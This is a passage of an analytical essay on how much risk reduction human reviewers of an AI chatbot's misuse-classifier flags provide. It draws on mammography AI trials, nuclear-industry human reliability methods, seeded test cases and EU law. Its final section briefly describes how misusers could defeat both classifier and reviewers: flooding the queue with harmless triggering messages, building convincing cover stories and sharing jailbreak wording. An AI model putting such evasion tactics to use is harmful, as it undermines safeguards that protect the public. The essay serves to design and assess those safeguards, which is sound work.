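After statistical adjustment, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. More than half of the extra cancers were in situ, meaning they hadn't spread into surrounding tissue. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts, and 204 of the women with accepted alerts had cancer. A second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway, but the result suggests that showing people a machine's assessment after they make their first judgment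 can work in routine practice.

The normal tag may have had the opposite effect. Among mammograms that the AI considered normal, radiologists who could see the tag found 20 cancers in 154,891 examinations (about 1.3 per 10,000), compared with 25 in 107,164 (about 2.3 per 10,000) for those who couldn't see it. The AI had missed all 45 cancers, so the lower rate is what automation bias would produce. Radiologists who used the AI software also spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on unclassified ones.

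The counts are small and unadjusted, and the difference is close to what chance could produce. Radiologists also decided when to use the software, and normal mammograms may be quicker to read with or without a tag. Even if the tag caused some misses, the possible loss of about one cancer per 10,000 of these examinations is much smaller than the overall gain of one per 1,000 women.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists didn't see the AI's results. Any examination the AI scored above a set risk threshold went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had selected it. This resembles parallel review, since either the radiologists or the software could send a case forward.

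These results may not transfer to misuse review. Users share methods that get past a classifier, so its weak spots can attract more cases, whereas tumors don't change their appearance to evade software. Conditions also change when nobody is trying to evade detection. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers tried Google's mammography system at 12 British sites, the cases differed enough from the earlier data that they had to recalibrate its threshold.

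Missed cancers also usually become known. The Swedish researchers could calculate sensitivity because women with interval cancers eventually received a diagnosis. A company may never learn what a user did with a dangerous answer, so it could copy MASAI's arrangement exactly and still not know whether it had achieved the same result.

In both studies, at least one radiologist also read every mammogram, including those the AI rated safe. The AI changed only how many radiologists read each one, or what they saw. The results are therefore good evidence that people can work well with machine prompts, but they aren't evidence for serial review, in which nobody reads unflagged cases.

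### Choosing an arrangement from measured responses

A company can't tell in advance whether its reviewers will follow a score too much or too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a way to measure this and choose an arrangement accordingly. They had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements as true or false. With each statement, people saw x, an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. The researchers calculated V(x), the share of judgments that were correct at each value of x.

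The estimates were calibrated, so statements with an estimate of 0.8 were true 80 percent of the time. Always following the AI would therefore be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. To get the most correct answers, a designer should give a case to a person only if:

V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)

At x = 0.5, people were right 62 percent of the time and the AI did no better than chance. When x was below 0.33 or above 0.69, the AI alone did better, mainly because people were overconfident in their own information. The researchers used V(x) to predict the accuracy of several arrangements, then tested them on new participants. The predictions were off by at most about 2 percentage points.

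| Who decides | What people see | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every case | No estimate for the statement | 68.9% |
| People decide every case | One of three broad estimates | 72.5% |
| People decide every case | The exact estimate | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | No estimate for the statement | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest | The exact estimate | 74.9% |

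The AI alone would have been right about 73.3 percent of the time. Hiding its estimate lowered accuracy by more than 3 percentage points when people decided every case, but by almost nothing when they decided only the uncertain ones. Hiding the estimate from reviewers may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly in a queue of borderline cases. People who saw the estimate also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the estimate was 0.5.

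However, the most accurate arrangement would be a poor backup for a misuse classifier, because reviewers would never see the violations that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. The formula weights all errors equally. Agarwal and colleagues note that designers can use other goals, and a company could give more weight to dangerous misses.

They didn't test recording people's judgments before showing them the AI's estimates. They argue that this would add little, because a statistical combination of people's judgments and the AI's estimates reached only 75.3 percent. But those people had already seen the estimates and may have put in less effort as a result, so the comparison doesn't show how much blind judgments would add. A company would have to test that on its own cases.

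### Testing reviewers with seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case with a known answer, placed unannounced in the review queue. A company can use seeded cases to measure its reviewers' conditional miss rate. A test could work like this:

1. Collect violations from tips, investigations and specialists who write new ones, and keep those that the current classifier scores as harmless. Add harmless cases that it flags, after two people have checked them without seeing the score.
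2. Place both kinds in the normal queue with realistic account histories. The software intercepts the verdicts so that no test leads to a ban or a call to the police.
3. Decide at random, for each reading, whether the reviewer sees the classifier's score.
4. Swap the score or label on some test cases, for example by showing "attack planning, 0.94" beside a harmless joke.
5. Calculate the miss rate on the violations separately for readings with and without the score, each with a confidence interval.

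The harmless cases show whether reviewers recognize violations or just flag everything. The swapped labels show how much the label changes reviewers' verdicts on the same conversation. If 30 percent of reviewers judge the joke a violation with the label and 10 percent do without it, the label accounts for the 20-point difference. The company should swap labels only on test cases, because a false label on a real case could make an innocent user lose an account or hide a real threat.

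Suppose that reviewers without the score miss 12 of 60 seeded violations, or 20 percent. A common formula for the 95 percent confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.20, n = 60 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 12 to 32 percent. With 240 cases and 48 misses, it would run from about 15 to 26 percent, so four times as many cases make it roughly half as wide. The 60 cases have to be different, because ten reviewers who each read the same six would provide much less information about the classifier's other misses.

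Measuring the effect of the score requires more readings than that. If reviewers really miss 20 percent of violations without the score and 40 percent with it, the company needs about 80 readings in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. It needs fewer if two reviewers read each case, one with the score and one without, because differences in difficulty between cases then don't affect the comparison.

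Finding 60 suitable violations may be the hardest part. When the chatbot company sampled conversations that scored just below its threshold, it found a miss about every three days, so collecting 60 that way would take about six months. The violations it finds may also be easier to recognize than the ones nobody has found. If so, reviewers would do worse on the undiscovered ones, and the true rate could lie above the whole interval.

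The best-known system of seeded cases is threat-image projection, which airports use. Software inserts the image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and after the screener decides, a message reveals the test. The airport can measure how often screeners miss threats during normal work, and screeners learn about misses they would otherwise never know about. Misuse reviewers need the same feedback. If the chatbot company seeded cases at the airports' rate of 1 to 4 percent, it would add 10 to 40 a day to its 1,000 flags, and 60 seeded cases would last less than a week.

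The main weakness is that people learn to recognize the tests. A screener may remember a pistol from last month's images, and a misuse reviewer may notice that test accounts have no payment history or that the conversations are unusually tidy. Reviewers also talk to one another. Once they recognize the tests, they can read those cases more carefully and the rest as before, which lowers the measured miss rate but not the real one.

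To make test cases harder for reviewers to recognize, the company can adapt them from real conversations after removing personal details, retire each one after a few uses and withhold the answers from the reviewers' managers. It can also ask reviewers at the end of a shift to guess which cases were tests. If they guess better than chance, or spend noticeably longer on the test cases, the company shouldn't trust the results.

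The company also has to repeat the test whenever it updates the classifier, because the new version will miss different cases. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography AI. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1 percent with the older one. It gave that score to 44.5 percent of interval cancers, which screening had not detected, compared with 45.0 percent before. The update improved the AI only on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

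## How much credit human review earns

Credit is the reduction in risk that a company may attribute to a protective measure in a safety argument. Suppose a company's classifier misses 5 percent of violations. If the company assumes that its reviewers catch nine in ten of those, it claims a tenfold credit for human review, and its estimate of undetected violations falls to 0.5 percent. Nuclear regulators have detailed rules on when a plant owner may claim credit for a person's action, and a company can apply most of them to a review queue.

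### Four criteria for manual action

The owner of a nuclear plant with a digital protection system has to consider what would happen if one hidden defect disabled all of the system's redundant parts. The NRC's Branch Technical Position 7-19 lets owners rule this out by testing alone, but only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs. Engineers might be able to test a very simple device that thoroughly, but nobody can do so for a classifier that reads ordinary language. The classifier's developer therefore has to assume that some defects remain and find another way to catch the violations they let through.

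A plant owner can also propose an operator's action as a backup. The NRC tells its reviewers to accept the proposal if it meets four criteria, which have close equivalents in misuse review.

| NRC criterion | Equivalent for misuse review | In a queue that the classifier fills and annotates |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has validated the action as feasible and reliable, using recognized human factors methods | The company has tested whether reviewers reach correct verdicts in the time they have | Not met if the company knows only how often reviewers uphold flags |
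| The supporting equipment is unlikely to share the automatic system's failure | Reviewers find and read cases with tools that still work when the classifier is wrong | Not met for misses |
| The equipment is accessible, works under the conditions of the event and is of adequate quality | Reviewers can open conversations during an outage, a surge or an attack | Met only if the tools can run without the classifier |
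| The displays and controls are good enough to keep the plant within its limits | Reviewers can see the whole conversation and can stop the user | Not met if they see only extracts or can only recommend action |

The second criterion covers everything the person depends on. In a serial queue, the classifier's flag is the reviewer's alarm, so the reviewer gets no alarm for a violation the classifier misses. If the classifier also chooses the excerpt the reviewer sees, its mistakes affect the display too.

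The same queue can meet the second criterion for false alarms. When a classifier wrongly flags a novelist, the flag itself sends the case to a reviewer, who can read the full conversation. The classifier's mistake hasn't altered that conversation, but a summary by the same model might repeat the mistake.

The NRC says that manual controls should connect downstream of anything the failure could affect, which is one way to make equipment independent. At Salem, the operators' switch worked because it opened the breakers through a part that hadn't jammed. For a misuse reviewer, the equivalent is a ban that acts directly on the account. If the reviewer's verdict only changes a label that the classifier service has to read before it blocks anyone, an outage of that service disables both the automatic block and the manual ban.

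Displays can also mislead people about whether an action has worked. The NRC warns that when safety equipment only partly starts but the display shows that it started, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if it hadn't started at all. A review tool that shows "account banned" while the same person continues on a second account could delay a company's response in the same way.

The NRC expects a detailed assessment of systems with high safety significance but can accept a less rigorous one for others. A company could likewise require full validation of human review for requests about biological weapons and accept much less for spam.

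### From time analysis to long-term monitoring

The first criterion requires the owner to validate the action. The NRC first proposed its guidance on how to do this in 2009, as an appendix. According to the NRC's *Manual Operator Actions in Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses* (2014), commenters asked for more help with uncertainty in the time estimates, and the staff revised the text in response. A later version, Attachment A of the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), divides the work into four phases.

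1. Analysis: the owner estimates how much time the event allows and how long operators need, step by step, and shows that there is a margin between the two.
2. Preliminary validation: a group that didn't do the analysis checks the estimate, for example by walking through the steps with operators.
3. Integrated system validation: crews perform the action in real time on a simulator that reproduces the plant.
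4. Long-term monitoring: the owner checks that operators can still perform the action as the plant, procedures and training change.

In the first phase, analysis, the NRC allows plant owners to count only the alarms, displays and controls that would still work during the event. For misuse review, the event is a classifier failure. If reviewers see only what the classifier flags, they never see the violations it misses, so for those violations human review fails the first phase.

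The company can continue the analysis for false alarms and repeat misuse. It would have to include every step between the flag and the effect: waiting in the queue, reading, consulting a specialist, getting a manager's approval and applying the ban. The NRC also expects owners to assume their minimum staffing and add the time to call in anyone else. A company with one reviewer on duty at night should therefore use the night-time figure.

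Expert estimates can be biased, so the NRC asks owners to use methods that limit bias. If the margin is under 30 minutes, it expects at least two methods of validation and examines the case more closely. A misuse company could time reviewers on old cases and compare the results with its queue managers' predictions. Someone other than the queue's designers should check the estimate.

The third phase's simulator tests must involve operating crews and include failures of the software and of the operators' displays. The NRC sets two requirements for the crews' times. Their average must be no longer than the estimate, and each crew must finish within the available time with the margin included. Under the same rule, a company couldn't average a fast day shift of reviewers with a slow night shift, because users can send dangerous requests at any hour.

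Seeded cases can measure a reviewer's judgment, but the third phase also calls for a drill of the whole process. The company could suppress the flags on a set of test violations, report some of them through its public form, and measure how long it takes somebody to stop the test accounts. It could repeat the drill with the model-written summaries switched off, or with five times the normal number of flags.

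Owners must check whether performance has declined, correct any decline promptly, and keep the results for inspectors, but they don't have to repeat the full simulator test periodically. At a company that screens for misuse, a new classifier, a changed threshold or high staff turnover could each invalidate an old result.

The NRC also addresses actions that people can't complete in time. Its advice is to consider automation.

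### The time test

Suppose a chatbot gives a user dangerous instructions 30 seconds after the request, and a reviewer reads the conversation six hours later. Human review earns no credit for preventing that answer, even if the reviewer's verdict is correct, because it came too late. Only an automatic block could have stopped the answer, unless the company holds some answers until a person approves them.

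Suppose a user plans a ten-day fraud campaign. The classifier flags the account at the end of day two, with eight days left, and a reviewer bans it within a day. That leaves a margin of seven days, so review can earn credit for preventing those seven days of fraud but not for the first three.

Whether a week is enough depends on how quickly the company would discover a mistake. One margin the NRC accepts is the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. Suppose a reviewer wrongly dismisses the fraud case. If a second reader checks dismissals within three days, the company can still stop the campaign. If the company checks them only in a monthly audit, it may not find the error until weeks after the campaign has ended.

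The result also depends on the harm the company wants to prevent. Six hours is too late to withhold instructions for an attack, but it may be early enough for police to prevent the attack itself. About eight months passed between OpenAI's ban and the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which was ample time for a review. A company therefore has to analyze the timing separately for each harm it claims to prevent, and include the time that police or anyone else would need to act.

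### Dependence between the two failures

Reviewers who have enough time may still make the same mistake as the classifier. Human reliability analysts account for linked errors with the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a method from the nuclear industry. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, illustrate the problem with two adjacent valves that an operator has to reopen after maintenance. The system works if either valve is open, and the operator forgets to reopen each valve once in 100 times. If an operator who forgets one always forgets the other, the system fails once in 100 times, rather than the once in 10,000 expected if the errors were independent.

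THERP has five levels of dependence. Let k be the chance that a person fails at the second task when nothing links it to the first. After a failure at the first task, the chance of failing at the second is:

- zero dependence: k
- low dependence: (1 + 19k) ÷ 20
- moderate dependence: (1 + 6k) ÷ 7
- high dependence: (1 + k) ÷ 2
- complete dependence: 1

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combine these into one formula, with a degree of dependence, a, that runs from 0 to 1:

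chance of a second failure = a + (1 − a) × k

The table shows the formulas' results for reviewers who miss 10 percent of violations and a classifier that misses 5 percent. These results assume that reviewers see every case and that either channel can trigger action.

| Dependence | a | Reviewers miss, given that the classifier missed | Both miss | Credit for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 10% | 0.5% | 10 times |
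| Low | 0.05 | 14.5% | 0.7% | 6.9 times |
| Moderate | 0.14 | 23% | 1.1% | 4.4 times |
| High | 0.5 | 55% | 2.8% | 1.8 times |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 5% | None |

The formulas also imply a limit on what better reviewers can achieve. If k were zero, reviewers would still miss a fraction a of the violations the classifier missed. With high dependence, even perfect training could therefore at most halve the number of missed violations. A company in that position would gain more by making the two channels less alike.

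THERP's formulas describe one human task after another, so applying them to a classifier and a reviewer is only an analogy. But the value of a can be calculated for any pair whose failures someone has counted. In the 50-reader mammography trial, unaided readers missed 24.7 percent of all cancers and 57.1 percent of those the software had failed to mark. With k = 0.247, this gives:

a = (0.571 − 0.247) ÷ (1 − 0.247) ≈ 0.43

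That is close to high dependence, even though these readers had not seen the software's output. Shared difficulty, which an earlier section expressed as a covariance, was enough to produce this dependence. In a serial queue, a is 1 by design for violations that the classifier misses.

The five levels are weakly supported. Yang and Park report that THERP's developers chose the values without a documented basis and recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years.

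Yang and Park's preliminary analysis used errors that student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. They list estimates of a for eight pairs of actions, which range from 0.20 to 1 and are all higher than THERP's value for moderate dependence. However, each estimate comes from no more than 16 students and one or two joint failures. The list also leaves out pairs where no student failed both actions.

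In the same analysis, estimated dependence between two errors was about 26 percentage points lower when the actions took place in different areas of the operators' interface. It was about 28 points higher when the actions involved different mental activities, such as diagnosing a problem and then acting on it, perhaps because these are often steps in the same task. So making two actions different in some way doesn't always make their errors more independent.

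IDHEAS-DEP, a newer NRC method, relies less on fixed levels. Analysts first identify the relationships that could link two failures, then model how the first failure changes the conditions under which people attempt the second task. For misuse review, those conditions could include a missing flag, a misleading summary or a queue that seems quiet because the classifier has stopped detecting a new tactic.

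### The tenfold limit in the process industry

Chemical companies often use a simpler rule. In layer of protection analysis, a method that the Center for Chemical Process Safety described in a 2001 book, engineers list the safeguards against an accident and assign each a probability of failing when needed. They usually assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten, so they credit the response with reducing the risk at most tenfold, unless the company has unusually good evidence for more.

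An operator's response to an alarm earns credit as a safeguard only under certain conditions. The alarm can't share a sensor or controller with the cause of the accident or with another safeguard that has already received credit. The operator needs enough time and a simple, written procedure, and the company has to test the arrangement and keep records. Under these rules, a classifier and the people who review its flags count as one layer against missed violations, because the reviewers' alarm comes from the classifier.

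Swain and Guttmann use the same one-in-ten figure in an example about a backup diesel generator. A technician tests the generator every Monday and forgets to reconnect it one time in 100. An inspector then overlooks the mistake one time in ten, so the generator stays disconnected after one test in 1,000. A second check on the fifth day, which misses the fault 5 percent of the time, reduces the average share of time the generator is disconnected from 0.1 to 0.06 percent. It can't do much better, because the generator has already been disconnected for four days by then. Similarly, a later search of account histories can shorten a fraud campaign but can't undo the fraud already committed.

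In misuse review, a tenfold credit for catching the classifier's misses would be very hard to earn. Let v be the share of the classifier's misses that reach reviewers by another route, and m the share of those that reviewers fail to recognize:

share of misses that remain = 1 − v × (1 − m)

To earn a tenfold credit, human review must leave no more than 10 percent of the classifiers' misses undetected. Even reviewers who never make a mistake would therefore need to receive at least 90 percent of the misses, a share written here as v. Suppose that user reports and outside tips bring them 20 percent, which would be a high share for private chats. Perfect reviewers would then leave 80 percent of the misses undetected, for a credit of only 1.25. Reviewers who recognize two-thirds of the violations they receive would leave about 87 percent undetected, for a credit of about 1.15.

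The company also has to allow for uncertainty in m, the reviewers' miss rate. In the earlier test with seeded cases, reviewers missed 12 of 60 violations, or 20 percent, with a confidence interval of 12 to 32 percent. A cautious safety argument would use 32 percent, which allows about a threefold credit even if every violation the classifier missed reached a reviewer. Using 20 percent would allow a fivefold credit. By the rule of three, reviewers would have to catch all of about 30 different violations that the classifier had missed to support a tenfold credit.

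### Credit for each function

A company can't give human review one overall figure, because reviewers do several jobs and evidence about one job mostly doesn't apply to the others. The table sets out a possible scheme, based on the NRC's criteria and the studies discussed earlier.

| Function | Evidence required | Credit if the evidence is good | Default without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering classifier misses | A route that bypasses the classifier, the share of misses it carries, and reviewers' conditional miss rate | The measured reduction, up to tenfold | None |
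| Removing false alarms | Verdicts on harmless flagged cases that reviewers judged from the full conversation without seeing the score | The measured fall in wrongly affected users | None; assume that reviewers uphold every flag |
| Stopping repeat misuse | Time from flag to effective ban, and the share of banned users who return | The share of later harm prevented | None beyond automatic measures |
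| Judging novel cases | Miss rate on new tactics, measured before anyone retrains the classifier or updates the instructions | The measured reduction, until the next update | None; assume that reviewers miss what the classifier misses |

A company should credit the removal of false alarms as fairness to users, not as protection against misuse. These two goals can conflict. If reviewers at the chatbot company could lift automatic blocks, they would spare most of the innocent users but release nine harmful conversations, so human review would earn negative credit for stopping misuse.

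For repeat misuse, the share of harm that review prevents depends on what happens after the verdict. If the ten-day fraud campaign causes the same amount of harm each day, a ban at the end of day three could prevent 70 percent of it. If 40 percent of banned users immediately continue from new accounts, the average falls to 42 percent. Reviewers' errors and campaigns that the classifier never flags would lower it further. Companies usually know how long their reviews take, so if they can also recognize returning users, this function of review may be the easiest to assess.

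Evidence about novel cases is harder to collect because cases don't stay novel for long. To test how reviewers respond to unfamiliar violations, the company would have to briefly withhold a few newly discovered ones from most reviewers, which it could justify only if an automatic measure already blocked those violations.

"None" in the last column means that a safety argument should give human review no credit, though reviewers may well catch some of these violations. This default gives the company a reason to measure what its reviewers do. A plant owner is in a similar position, since good operators may save a plant even when nobody has validated their actions.

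### What safety cases and developers claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) outlines one for an AI assistant. In it, a hypothetical developer hires a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and estimates how much effort defeating them takes. The developer then uses a quantitative model to estimate how much that effort would deter real misusers, and keeps updating its estimate of risk after release.

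That approach credits the safeguards as a whole. If reviewers ban the red team's accounts and slow it down, their work adds to the measured effort without needing a separate miss rate. It also tests the safeguards against opponents who adapt, which a fixed set of seeded cases can't do.

The total effort a red team needs to get past the safeguards doesn't show how much of the protection comes from human review. Running the test with and without review would show this. Suppose the red team needs 50 hours to get dangerous instructions from the full system and 48 hours with review switched off. Review would have added only two hours, and a safety case that called it a second line of defense would be misleading. The reviewers also shouldn't know when the red team is at work, or they may be more alert than usual.

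Developers' public reports mostly describe what reviewers are for. OpenAI says it uses people because they can judge intent and nuance, which is a claim about sorting flags. Its review of possible child exploitation is serial, so reviewers can't earn any credit for catching what that classifier misses. The enforcement totals from OpenAI and Anthropic don't include a conditional miss rate, so under the table's scheme they wouldn't support that credit either. The companies may have better evidence that they keep private, partly to avoid helping people evade detection.

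A company could publish some of this without revealing its methods. For example, it could report the median time from flag to ban, the number of seeded violations in its latest test, and the share that reviewers caught with and without the classifier's score. An outside auditor could check the underlying cases.

### Legal duties on human oversight

European law requires human involvement in some automated decisions but assigns it no credit. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

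Awareness may not be enough, since warning the students in Skitka's experiment with pairs did not reduce their omission errors. Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, and generally requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is closer to an independent second reading, although both people still start from the match the system proposed.

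The Article 14 duties apply only to high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for listed purposes such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Content moderation is not itself a listed purpose, so most misuse classifiers probably fall outside Article 14, though one that a company ran on behalf of the police might be covered.

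The EU's Digital Services Act is more directly relevant, because it covers how online services moderate content. Online platforms, apart from most small companies, must let users complain free of charge about a moderation decision for at least six months after it is made. A platform can't decide these complaints by automated means alone, and suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The act sets no minimum review time per complaint and doesn't require staff to reach a judgment before they see the classifier's.

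People who have reported illegal content can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Their complaints can bring content that a classifier missed to a human reviewer, so they are more useful as a second channel than appeals against bans. But somebody has to see the content and report it first. The act defines an online platform as a service that spreads information to the public, so these rules may not cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

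A company can comply with both laws and still have reviewers who miss nearly everything the classifier misses. Evidence of compliance can show that qualified people are present and have the authority to act, which are parts of the NRC's first and fourth criteria, but it can't replace measuring what they catch.

### Whether plant methods fit adversaries who adapt

Figures from power plants, where faults such as worn valves are accidental, may mean little in misuse review, because people who want to misuse a chatbot look for what reviewers miss. If one of them finds wording that gets past both the classifier and the reviewers, others can copy it, and a joint failure rate of 0.5 percent could rise sharply within days.

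An adversary can also deliberately create a common cause of failure. They could hide a real violation among thousands of harmless messages that trigger the classifier, leaving reviewers only seconds for each case. Or they could build a long, convincing cover story that deceives both the classifier and the reviewer. A company that tested its reviewers only on quiet days would have no evidence of how they perform under either attack.

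These are strong reasons not to copy the numbers, but the criteria can be used without them. The NRC says that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely a hidden digital defect is to cause a common-cause failure, so it asks owners to assume that the failure has happened and show what would still work. A company can likewise assume that a new jailbreak, a way around a chatbot's safeguards, has defeated the classifier, then ask how a reviewer would find out, what they would see, whether they could act in time and whether the ban would work.

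The NRC is similarly cautious about scoring diversity. It notes that nobody has benchmarked the quantitative method in Wood and colleagues' 2010 report, and that the method shouldn't be the only basis for calling a system diverse enough. Swain and Guttmann also made modest claims for their probabilities, which they thought adequate for comparing arrangements within a plant and for rough comparisons between plants. The final edition, *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, is also meant to help users recognize equipment, policies and procedures that are likely to cause errors, which doesn't require probabilities.

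For misuse review, the same approach would favor parallel routes over a purely serial queue and full conversations over summaries, even if nobody could say how much safer they were. The criteria are still limited, because a company reviewing misuse has to keep adding to its list of events to prepare for as users invent new tactics, whereas plant engineers can draw up a fairly stable list. Any credit for human review should therefore expire on a set date, and the company should withdraw it early if an attack gets past both the classifier and the reviewers.
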